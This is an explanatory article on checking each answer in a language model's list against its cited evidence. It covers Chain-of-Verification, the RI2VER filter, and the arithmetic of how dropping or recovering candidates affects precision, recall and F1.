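# Checking each answer of a language model against its cited evidence: what a second pass does to error rates

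## How a second pass over each candidate works, and how its effect is measured

Per-candidate verification is a method for removing errors from lists that a language model has written. People often ask such models questions with many correct answers, such as every trial of a certain vaccine or every ruling that cites a certain law. The model reads some documents, writes a list, and cites passages for each item. A further model call then checks each item separately against its cited passages and keeps or drops it. In an early version, described in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), a model checked its own answers from memory, without documents.

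### From the question to the final list

A film that answers the request "1990s Indian and folklore romance films" has to be from the 1990s, be Indian, be a romance and involve folklore. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (Scales, Schärli and Bousquet, 2025) includes part of a model's reply to this request, from an experiment at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5, a model family from 2024.

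First, a search program converts the question and every document in the collection into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. It then picks the documents whose numbers best match the question's. Here it picks forty, each with text from the Wikipedia page of one film or book. Retrieving documents and giving them to the model with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

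In the first pass, the model reads the question and all forty documents in one call and proposes candidate answers. For each candidate, it writes down the supporting passages (the cited evidence), any opposing passages, some reasoning, and a verdict of true or false. The prompt tells the model to gather candidates generously and filter them afterwards, so the record also includes candidates the model rejected.

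The record includes *Roja*, a 1992 Tamil-language film about a village girl whose husband is held by militants in Jammu and Kashmir. In its reasoning, the model gives the film's year, country and genre, concludes that *Roja* is an Indian romance from the 1990s, and marks it true. It never mentions folklore, which the question also requires. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a catalogue of the ways search agents fail, calls this "constraint neglect", meaning that the model accepts a candidate that fails an explicit condition of the question. When Scales and colleagues sorted the same collection by single conditions, they listed *Roja* as a 1990s film, an Indian film and a romance, but not under folklore, even as a debatable case. *Roja* is therefore a false positive, a wrong answer in the final list.

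In the second pass, the verifier, which can be the same model or another one, gets a prompt with the question, the name *Roja* and the page cited for it. It has to give evidence for and against, reasoning on each relevant criterion, and a verdict. The prompt omits the other films and the first pass's conclusion about *Roja*. The missing folklore should be easier to detect with only one page to read and one film to judge. After one such call per candidate, ordinary code collects the accepted candidates into the final list.

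The second pass can improve the list in two ways. It can drop a wrong candidate that the first pass accepted, like *Roja*. It can also recover a correct candidate that the first pass wrote down and then rejected, provided that the system also sends rejected candidates to the verifier, as Scales and colleagues do. Otherwise, the second pass can only shorten the list.

The first pass limits how complete the final list can be, because a verifier checks only the candidates that the first pass proposed. For example, *Laal Paree*, another Indian romance from the 1990s in the same collection and arguably a folklore film, is missing from the model's final list. A verifier can restore it if the first pass proposed it and judged it false, but not if the first pass never proposed it.

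### Why a second judgement might beat the first

It isn't obvious that a second pass should reduce errors, because the verifier often has the same weights as the model that made the mistake and is given less text.

A verifier may benefit from having only one or two pages to read, because models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant from it. The drop was similar when the evidence came right before the question. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most declined steadily up to 128,000 tokens, and some declined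 sharply after that. Models that reason before answering declined less.

The number of decisions in one prompt also matters. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested sixteen models on tasks that are trivial one at a time, such as telling whether a film review is positive. The models had to process up to 2,000 items in one prompt and report a total. The test used only items that every model had got right in isolation. Success fell slightly at 20 to 100 items and was below 20% at 2,000, and the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the text. The measure is strict, since one error usually makes the total wrong: a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each item would get all 500 items right only about 61% of the time. A first pass over forty documents is also in the range where the loss was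 small. The result therefore supports splitting up the work, but less strongly than the drop at 2,000 items suggests.

Candidates that share a prompt also affect one another. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches flipped 11–22% of the decisions on harmful comments and on short student answers. One correct student answer was graded correct on its own, partial in two batches and correct in a third, each time with high confidence. Yet agreement with human labels across the whole set hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence that grading candidates separately stops the other items in a batch from affecting the verdict, but weak evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate. Flips were also rare (2.9–3.9%) on an easy task, deciding whether a review is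 favourable. Whether a film counts as folklore is much less clear-cut. Scales and colleagues themselves marked *Sahasa Veerudu Sagara Kanya*, the other film on the model's list, as debatable.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The small model, Qwen2.5-3B, shifted towards accepting everything, while the larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, changed less. A verifier that shifts towards acceptance is of little use as a filter, so this is probably the best practical reason to use separate calls with small models.

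The last argument for a fresh prompt is that it contains no earlier verdict for the model to copy. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that models tend to repeat their own errors when these are still in the context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which a model reviewed 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, either in a new session or in the conversation that had produced the work. The model scored only slightly higher in the new session (28.6% against 27.1%), a difference well within chance.

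Running the second pass in a fresh prompt hides the first verdict, but the same model still has the tendencies that led to it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers and found the smallest gains when a model checked its own solutions. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Those tests covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and the verifier had no source to consult. When the prompt includes the cited page, the model can check the answer against it, even if it shares the first pass's tendencies.

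### Support and truth

From a cited page, a verifier can establish only whether the page supports the candidate. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard test. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the statement word for word. In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never states his age.

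The test does not assess whether P is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to a separate check. Even a faultless verifier will therefore accept a wrong film if the cited page gives the wrong year for it, and will drop a correct film if the cited page doesn't mention folklore.

This second case is common. In *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) manually checked correct answers that their filter had rejected, 100 from each of two datasets. The verifier (Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024) had insufficient evidence in 83% of cases in one dataset and 73% in the other, and it misread adequate evidence in 12% and 26%. A better verifier would therefore not have prevented most of these rejections.

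Support also comes in degrees, which a true-or-false verdict can't record. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) rates citations on a five-level scale because a claim can be present in the source and still mislead, for instance when the answer omits a crucial qualifier or reverses the direction of a finding. The paper treats the suitability of the source as a separate question, which a true-or-false verdict also leaves out.

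Experiments usually score answers by whether they match gold answers, a reference list compiled in advance, rather than by whether they are true or supported by the evidence. These lists are incomplete, so measured error rates always depend partly on the list used. In the same hand check, 62% and 48% of the sampled "false positives" were not real errors, because the reference list lacked the answer or gave it under another name or at another level of detail.

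### Scoring the list and scoring the verifier

Precision is the share of listed answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct answers that are on the list, and the rest are missed answers. Either measure is easy to raise on its own. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research questions, describes agents that add low-confidence guesses to their lists to raise recall, which lowers precision. The usual combined measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

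The verifier has two error rates. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Lu and colleagues, like many others, call this the "false positive rate". Its false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Its retention is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, which equals one minus the false rejection rate. The quality of the final list depends on both error rates and on the share of correct candidates among those the verifier receives.

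Suppose a share p of the candidates is correct. The verifier accepts a share r of the correct ones (its retention) and a share f of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Out of all candidates, pr are then correct and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. So the precision of the accepted list is

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before verification, the odds that a candidate is correct are p to 1 − p. Verification multiplies these odds by r/f, so precision rises whenever r is larger than f. This is a weak requirement, since the verifier only has to accept correct candidates at a higher rate than wrong ones.

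The benefit of verification depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are wrong beforehand. Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of correct answers (r = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). If 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it drops 560 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, and precision rises from 0.20 to 0.43. If 950 are correct, it drops 35 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Precision still rises, from 0.95 to 0.98, but nearly three quarters of the dropped answers are correct.

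The calculation holds r and f fixed, which overstates the verifier's benefit. Wrong candidates that get past a competent first pass tend to be plausible, so a similar model will probably accept a larger share of them than of wrong candidates picked at random.

### When dropping an answer raises F1

How good does a verifier have to be for F1 to rise? There is an exact rule for counts pooled into a single list. Let G be the number of gold answers, L the length of the list, and T the number of correct answers on it. Precision is T/L and recall is T/G, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

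F1 = 2T / (L + G)

Drop a batch of b answers, of which c are correct. The new F1 is 2(T − c) / (L + G − b). This is larger than the old one exactly when (T − c)(L + G) is larger than T(L + G − b). Multiply out, cancel T(L + G) on both sides, and what remains is

c/b < T / (L + G) = F1/2

So dropping a batch of answers raises F1 only if the share of correct answers in it is below half the current F1. By the same algebra, adding a batch raises F1 only if that share is above half the current F1.

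Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a closely related rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a classifier attaches accurate probabilities to its answers, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 it can reach. As F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off cannot exceed one half. A filter tuned for F1 therefore keeps every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and may keep some that are more likely wrong. Someone who has to act on every item of the list may want a much stricter filter.

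An example with small numbers: a question has 20 gold answers, and the first pass lists 20, of which 15 are right.

| List | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After dropping 1 right and 4 wrong | 14 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Then recovering 2 right and 1 wrong | 16 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Instead, dropping 3 right and 2 wrong from the first list | 12 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

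The threshold is half of the current F1, which is 0.375 at the start. A batch with 1 right answer in 5 has a share of 0.20, well below the threshold, so dropping it raises F1. The threshold is then 0.40. Two thirds of the recovered batch is right, well above the threshold, so adding it raises F1 even though it lowers precision slightly.

In the last row, the verifier dropped five answers, as in the second row, and precision rose from 0.75 to 0.80. But three of the five (0.60) were right, so F1 fell to 0.69. Precision rises whenever the share of right answers among those dropped is lower than in the whole list. F1 rises only when that share is below half the current F1, which is a much stricter condition. If a paper reports only precision, readers can't tell whether F1 rose or fell.

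Many papers, including those of Gupta and colleagues and Scales and colleagues, compute F1 for each question and then average over questions. The rule still holds within each question, using that question's F1, but it is only approximate for the average, because a single answer weighs more on a short list than on a long one. Suppose the example also has a second question with one gold answer, which the first pass got right. The average F1 is then 0.875. If the verifier drops four wrong answers from the long list and the single correct answer from the short list, F1 pooled over both questions rises from 0.76 to 0.81, as the rule predicts when one fifth of the dropped answers are correct, but the average falls to 0.42.

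## Chain-of-Verification in 2023: checking a list without any documents

Much of the later work on checking a model's answers one at a time starts from Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta AI and ETH Zürich published in September 2023. A single model writes a list, generates questions to test it, answers them without any documents, and then writes the list again. Any improvement has to come from information already in the model that was missing from its first list.

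The main experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023. It is very weak by today's standards, so the results are more useful for comparing variants of the method than for predicting how much a current model would gain.

### The four steps

The running example is the request "Name some politicians who were born in NY, New York", which the group put to ChatGPT. In the first step, the model drafts an answer that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Of these three, only Trump was born in New York.

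Next, the model uses the request and its draft to write verification questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" and "Where was Donald Trump born?" It words them without a template. In the third step it answers them, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. In the last step it uses the draft, questions and answers to write a revised list. The new list omits Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump, and has Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez after him.

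The last step affects how the results should be interpreted, because the model rewrites the list itself instead of having code collect the accepted candidates. It can therefore add a name, correct one, or keep one that its own answer has just contradicted.

### What the model can see while it checks

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four ways of running the check, which differ in what the prompt contains besides the verification question and some worked examples. Llama 65B needed the examples because Meta had not trained it to follow instructions.

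| Variant | What the model sees when it answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" | How it compares the answer with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft with Clinton on it, and the questions and answers so far | While writing the final list |
| Two-step | All the questions together, but no draft | While writing the final list |
| Factored | Only this question | While writing the final list |
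| Factor+revise | Only this question | In a separate prompt for each question, before the final rewrite |

In the joint variant, the model can still see that its draft lists Clinton among people born in New York when it answers the question of where she was born, so it may well repeat the mistake. The two-step variant hides the draft, but the model still sees the questions about Trump and Bloomberg. In the factored variant, the model answers each question in a separate call, which makes this variant the closest precursor of per-candidate verification.

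Factor+revise adds an explicit comparison between the draft and the model's separate answers. In the paper's example, a draft about the Mexican–American War dates the secession of Texas to the revolution of 1835. The model answers 1836 when asked separately when Texas seceded, and the comparison flags a conflict. The revised text leaves out the secession. It also leaves out the true statement that Mexico still considered Texas its own territory, which none of the questions shown had tested. A rewrite can therefore lose correct material that no verifier rejected.

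For a text with s sentences and f facts, factor+revise needs up to 1 + s + 2f separate calls, so a biography with 8 sentences and 16 facts could take 41. Many of these calls can run at the same time.

### What it did for Llama 65B

The tests covered short factual questions, biographies, and two kinds of list. A dash means the paper gives no result for that variant.

| Task | Measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
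|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (56 questions) | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Wikipedia-category lists (55 questions) | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| MultiSpanQA (418 questions) | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies | FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

The Wikidata questions all have the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with the profession and the city changing. The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama's drafts contained on average 0.59 right names and 2.95 wrong ones. After the two-step check, 0.38 right and 0.68 wrong names remained. The check cut the wrong names by 77% and the right ones by 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the drop in right names "only a relatively small reduction", which understates a loss of more than a third.

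Multiplying the per-question averages by 56 questions gives about 33 right and 165 wrong names for the drafts, and about 21 right and 38 wrong for the two-step lists. The factored variant ended with the same 21 right names and about 44 wrong ones. These totals are small, and the two-step variant's apparent lead over the factored one is only six wrong names.

The paper understandably gives no recall for this task, since each question has around 600 gold answers and the lists average less than one right name, or about a thousandth of the total, both before and after the check. F1 would fall by about a third after the check. Deleting names lowers F1 when the fraction of them that are right is more than half of F1, and here about 8% of the deleted names were right, while F1 was far lower than that. The check helps someone who wants a few reliable names, but neither list is much use for finding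 all the politicians born in Boston.

MultiSpanQA is the only test with reported recall. Its questions have several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Here too, the model had no documents. With the factored variant, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the rewrite must have added or corrected some. For example, the model can replace a wrong date in its draft if it recalls the right one when asked directly.

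FActScore, the measure used for the biographies, splits the text into single statements and uses a model with access to retrieved text to estimate what percentage of them the evidence supports. The score rose from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of statements fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the two gives rough counts per biography. Supported statements fell from about 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported ones from about 7.3 to 3.5. This is a much better trade-off than on the Wikidata lists. The explicit comparison seems to account for most of the improvement, since the factored variant without it kept fewer supported statements (about 7.5) and more unsupported ones (about 4.2).

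A high FActScore is also possible with very little text. SelfCheckGPT, a competing method that compares several samples from the model, reached 76.5 at its strictest setting, which left three statements per biography. Measures like FActScore also credit any supported claim, even if it is irrelevant to the request. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-tested five ways of training models to be more factual and found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

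### Category counts that don't match the precision

The category questions are harder. Each has about eight gold answers, taken from a Wikipedia category such as Mexican animated horror films or endemic orchids of Vietnam. The questions are of the same family as the film request in the Google DeepMind experiment, though Scales and colleagues describe this selection as easier because it leaves out questions that combine conditions.

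Two rows in this part of the results can't be right as printed. For the two-step variant, the paper reports 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong answers per question, which gives a precision of 0.49, but the printed precision is 0.21. For the factored variant, it reports 0.52 right and 1.52 wrong answers, which gives a precision of 0.25 instead of the printed 0.22. The version published at the ACL conference in 2024 has the same figures.

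The precision figures are probably the reliable ones. The 0.22 appears again in a separate table on question types, and the text describes the factored variant as the best for this task, which would be false if the two-step variant had reached 0.49. Precision quite likely rose from 0.12 to a little over 0.2.

The counts for the two better variants don't fit their precisions, so they are not good evidence of high retention, even though they suggest that more than 90% of the correct answers survived (0.50 or 0.52 out of 0.55 per question). The counts for the draft and the joint variant do fit their precisions. Between those two, correct answers fell from 0.55 to 0.30 per question and wrong ones from 4.05 to 1.69. Precision went up, but with eight gold answers per question, pooled F1 fell from about 0.09 to 0.06.

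### Hiding the draft and separating the questions

The joint variant performed worst of the CoVe variants on every task. Dhuliawala and colleagues take this as evidence that models copy their earlier errors.

Going from the joint to the two-step variant hides the draft, which raised precision by 0.07 on the Wikidata lists and 0.06 on the category lists. Going from two-step to factored separates the questions from one another, which lowered precision by 0.04 on one task and raised it by 0.01 on the other. This is decent evidence for hiding the earlier answer, but practically none for judging each candidate in its own call. The experiment did not test checking with documents, for which AtomCite, a 2026 system, provides a comparison between one shared transcript and separate checks.

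### Why a second question gets a better answer

Chain-of-Verification depends on the model answering verification questions more accurately than it lists names. On the Wikidata task, about 17% of the names that Llama listed were right. When the model answered a verification question about each name, about 70% of the answers were right.

The two figures measure different things, though. A list entry is right if the person was born in the city, while a verification answer is right if it gives the person's real birthplace. "Chicago" therefore counts as right for Hillary Clinton, even though she was a wrong entry on the list. The 70% measures how often the model recalls a birthplace correctly when given a name. Finding names that fit a city is harder, because there are hundreds of possible answers and many famous people lived in the city without being born there. CoVe uses the easier birthplace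 question to check each name on the list.

This also suggests why correct answers disappear. When a verifier answers open questions from memory, its mistakes mostly remove correct candidates. Suppose the model gets 30% of birthplaces wrong, whether or not the person belongs on the list. If the person belongs, a wrong birthplace will usually be some other city, so the model drops a correct answer. If the person doesn't belong, a wrong birthplace usually does no harm, because any other city also contradicts the draft. By this rough estimate, the check should remove about 30% of the correct answers, and the actual net loss was 36%.

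Yes/no questions make the model more likely to accept a wrong answer. A question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim being checked, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. In their test on the category lists, the factored variant reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. A fixed template ("Does X answer the question") gave 0.16. In the joint variant, where the model could see its draft while answering, open and yes/no questions both gave 0.15. The test had only 55 questions with short lists, so the 0.03 difference between open and yes/no questions in the factored variant amounts to a handful of answers, and the only evidence that ChatGPT tends to agree is a few screenshots.

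Newer models still have trouble rejecting plausible falsehoods. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 judged whether a song had held a certain place in the American charts in a certain week. They rejected false claims less often when the song had held that place a week earlier or later than when it was a random top-ten song. Smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained on their outputs) kept more of the ability to accept true statements than of the ability to reject false ones. A verifier that judges a named candidate true or false does the same kind of task, so this weakness probably matters beyond CoVe, though evidence in the prompt should reduce it.

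### Reruns on newer models

Later groups have mostly tried CoVe on questions with a single answer, often in mathematics or science. On these questions, the method has to correct a wrong answer, because deleting it would leave no answer at all.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) with other correction methods on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. With CoVe, average accuracy across the models rose from 80.8% to 83.0% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, but fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on common-sense questions. The largest reported gain, on the science test GPQA, is 18.85 points in the results table but 23.24 in the text, so this section does not rely on it. On a mathematics test, the paper counts one model call per problem for CoVe, which suggests something like the joint variant, the weakest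 of the original four.

In the same study, CoVe corrected 40.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on three difficult tests and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. At these rates, CoVe raises accuracy only when a model starts below about 84%. Above that, the model makes too few errors for the corrections to make up for the spoiled answers. On HotpotQA, the rates were 52.1% and 6.7%, which puts the break-even point at about 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 88%, so CoVe should have changed its accuracy very little. Across the three tests, RARR, which looks up evidence on the web, corrected more of the wrong answers (47.1%) and spoiled fewer of the right ones (4.5%).

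Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They chose the factored variant because it keeps the model from repeating its original reasoning, and ran it on eight open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Average scores across six benchmarks rose for three models and fell for five. Qwen 2.5 32B gained the most, from 52.7% to 60.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 58.2% to 55.0%.

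The largest gains were on competition mathematics, with GPT-OSS-20B rising from 21% to 39% on one set of problems. On arithmetic word problems, which the models mostly solved already, seven of the eight models got worse. On common-sense questions, five got worse, two stayed the same and one gained a point. This is probably because the last step gives the model a second try, which helps with difficult problems but puts correct answers to easy ones at risk. Samanta and colleagues remark that gains from self-correction often reflect repeated sampling more than error detection. Each benchmark had only 100 problems (40 in one case), so any single difference of a few points is weak evidence.

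Other researchers have moved the check into training. In *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a model learns to verify its own answer in writing as part of its reasoning. The paper reports fewer wrong answers with little loss of correct ones, whereas the competing methods reduced errors mainly by declining to answer.

### Adding documents and databases

Dhuliawala and colleagues called retrieval the obvious next step, and their own results gave some evidence that it was needed. PerplexityAI, which searches before it answers, scored lower on biographies overall than Llama with CoVe (61.6 against 71.4) but did better on the rarest facts, which a model can't check from memory if it never learned them.

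*Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising* (2024) applied the idea to retrieval-augmented generation, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval agents, lists the combination as a standard pattern. The system drafts an answer, extracts the checkable claims, retrieves evidence for each one, and revises the text with citations. According to *SoK*, this roughly doubles the waiting time and fails when the collection lacks the relevant document. Sometimes the system attaches an irrelevant passage to a claim to satisfy the required format. Scales and colleagues, who call CoVe conceptually similar to their own verification step, avoid the extra search by reusing the documents cited in the first pass.

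*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, which answers each verification question from engineering documents and searches again when its confidence is low. The main table compares it with plain CoVe and plain retrieval on engineering data, but all nine numbers in the table also appear in the 2023 paper as results for other conditions. For instance, the FActScore of 71.4 listed for CoVe-RAG+ is the 2023 score for Llama 65B on biographies without retrieval. Whatever the reason for the match, the table cannot be used as independent evidence that retrieval improves CoVe.

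Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) made a much better comparison in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on more than 500 prompts about compounds and materials. CoVe without tools improved none of the types of claim they measured. They also built a checker that looks up each claim in scientific databases and, if the claim is wrong, gives the model the recorded value and asks for a correction. This checker reduced the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

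The models made no mistakes on the formulas of well-known compounds but got 58% wrong among the most recent ones, where memory helps least. The database helped more when a model made more errors without it. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%, while the changes for Claude Sonnet 5 (10% to 8%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 0%) were small enough to be due to chance.

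The checker in this study is a program that compares values, so the result supports checking against external facts in general but is weak evidence of how well a language model judges a cited page. In an additional test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of the formulas wrong and gained nothing from the check, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the program couldn't read. For formation energies, the checker caught only 19% of the wrong values, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. When the checker flagged an error and supplied the right value, the models corrected it in 80% to 97% of cases, depending on the type of claim.

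## RI2VER: filtering a long, noisy list when one passage is not enough

Like Chain-of-Verification, RI2VER breaks the check of each candidate answer into questions, but it answers them from Wikipedia passages instead of from memory. Chen and colleagues at NYU Shanghai, New York University and Princeton designed it for questions with long lists of answers, where the evidence for a single answer may be spread over two pages. They tested it with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B below), which date from 2024 and are now old.

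### Reading 200 passages one at a time

The paper's example is the question "Who were employed by the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School?" A search program ranks 100-word passages from Wikipedia and keeps the best 1,000. The first-pass model, called the reader, receives each of the top 200 in a separate call and lists every answer that the passage fully or partly supports. Code then merges the lists.

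According to one passage, Michael Tree taught at both Juilliard and Curtis. According to another, Ivan Galamian and Renée Longy were colleagues at Juilliard before Galamian joined Curtis. Galamian therefore meets both conditions, while Longy is only shown to meet one. She still becomes a candidate because the second pass can look for evidence that she taught at Curtis.

Reading this way finds nearly all the answers in the passages. On QAMPARI, one of the two test collections, the 8B reader listed 69.5% of the gold answers, and the 200 passages contained only 72.5%. But about nine in ten of its candidates were wrong. For example, when asked which film Paul Heller produced, it took *A Railway Collision* from a passage about a different producer, Robert W. Paul. When the same model read all 200 passages in one prompt, 26.6% of its candidates were correct, compared with 10.2% before, but it found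 only 37.8% of the gold answers.

### One test per condition

The 8B model then turns the question into true-or-false tests with a blank for the candidate's name. For the Curtis question, the three tests are whether the candidate is a person's name, whether that person was employed at Curtis, and whether that person was employed at Juilliard. The first, a category test, removes candidates such as "Field Concert Hall".

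For the category test, the verifier receives only the passage that the candidate came from. For each of the other tests, the system puts the candidate's name into the test, uses that as a search query, and adds the best match from the 1,000 passages. A search for Renée Longy and Curtis can therefore find one of the 800 passages that the reader never received.

The verifier is always the 8B model, even when the 70B model is the reader. It writes no reasoning, and the system takes whichever answer, "True" or "False", the model gives the higher probability. A candidate must pass every test to stay on the list.

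The verifier is prompted to answer "False" if the passages are irrelevant or insufficient, so a lack of evidence counts against the candidate. Negative conditions reverse this effect. One question in RoMQA, the other collection, is which members of the Royal Society received the Order of Australia but never worked for the University of Oxford. The system tests whether each candidate worked for Oxford and keeps those for whom the answer is "False", so someone whose employers appear in none of the passages should pass.

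### What the filter did to the lists

QAMPARI has 1,000 test questions. Half have one condition, such as films written by Stephen King. Another 200 require answers that meet several conditions at once, like the Curtis question, and 300 are chains, where one answer leads to the next, such as who directed a film that King wrote. RoMQA has 7,000 questions with an average of 108 gold answers each. All figures in the table are percentages, before and after the second pass.

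| Collection | Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 when the reader gets all passages in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 8B | 10.2 → 31.4 | 69.5 → 60.2 | 16.3 → 36.3 | 28.1 |
| QAMPARI | 70B | 27.8 → 37.2 | 66.5 → 58.9 | 35.4 → 40.7 | 33.6 |
| RoMQA | 8B | 6.5 → 15.4 | 44.2 → 32.1 | 8.4 → 15.8 | 10.7 |
| RoMQA | 70B | 12.9 → 19.6 | 40.2 → 31.5 | 14.4 → 19.2 | 12.2 |

F1 rose in all four cases, but the 20-point gain for the 8B reader on QAMPARI is measured against a list in which nine-tenths of the answers were wrong. The whole procedure scored 8 points higher than reading all passages in one prompt with the 8B reader, and 7 points higher with the 70B reader. Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.17 points for the two collections, but that number matches the average for QAMPARI alone over three readers, the two above and T5, an older and smaller model. Including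 the two RoMQA results lowers the average to about 9.2.

The second pass also takes time, because the number of calls grows with the number of candidates times the number of conditions. With the 8B model on one A100 graphics processor, it raised the time per question from 6.8 to 32.9 seconds.

### Why the noisier list gained more

The same verifier checked both readers' candidates, so its error rates on the two lists can be compared. On QAMPARI, recall after the check was 87% of recall before it for the 8B reader's candidates and 89% for the 70B reader's. Together with the precision figures, these ratios imply that the verifier accepted about 22% of the 8B reader's wrong candidates and about 58% of the 70B reader's. These rates are rough because the published figures are averages over questions.

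| 100 candidates from | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B reader | 10 | 90 | 9 | 19 |
| 70B reader | 28 | 72 | 25 | 42 |

The 8B list gained more because it had more wrong candidates and the verifier caught a much larger share of them. Many of the 8B reader's mistakes come from passages unrelated to the question, and the verifier can reject these by checking the passage again. The 70B reader probably makes fewer such mistakes, so a larger share of its wrong candidates are close calls. If the verifier had accepted only 22% of the 70B reader's wrong candidates, as it did with the 8B reader's, precision on the 70B list would have reached about 61% instead of 37%.

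The verifier was also the weaker of the two models. The paper doesn't test the 70B model as verifier, so it's unclear how much a stronger verifier would have helped. Filtering the 70B list was still worthwhile, since only about 9% of the dropped candidates were right, well under half the F1 score of 35.4%.

The filter also makes it safer to read further down the search results. As the 70B reader processed all 1,000 passages, precision after the check stayed around 36–38% while recall kept rising.

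### Splitting the question

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the check one at a time, using the 8B reader, to see which ones mattered. The first row gives F1 for the full system, and the other rows give the change in points.

| Version | One condition | Intersections | Chains | RoMQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 25.1 | 53.9 | 42.0 | 15.8 |
| No extra passage | −1.6 | −3.1 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
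| No category test | −1.2 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| No condition tests | −8.7 | −24.1 | −18.5 | −5.8 |
| One test against the whole question | −1.2 | −8.4 | −6.5 | −2.6 |

Testing each answer once against the whole question, instead of splitting the question into its conditions, lowers the score only slightly when there is one condition, but by 8.4 points on intersections. The paper doesn't specify which passages the verifier saw in that version. Removing the extra passage alone lowers the score by only about 3 points on intersections, so even if the verifier didn't have it, most of the loss probably comes from not splitting the question.

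Splitting can lose more correct answers, because each added test can reject some. If three independent tests each keep 95% of the correct answers, 86% pass all three, close to the 87% that the verifier kept on QAMPARI.

Using more than one extra passage per test did not improve results further. On QAMPARI, F1 was 28.8% with no extra passage, 32.3% with one and 30.3% with five, and RoMQA showed the same pattern. These runs scored lower overall than the main experiment, so only the trend is informative. Most of these questions need at most two passages, and any others may distract the model.

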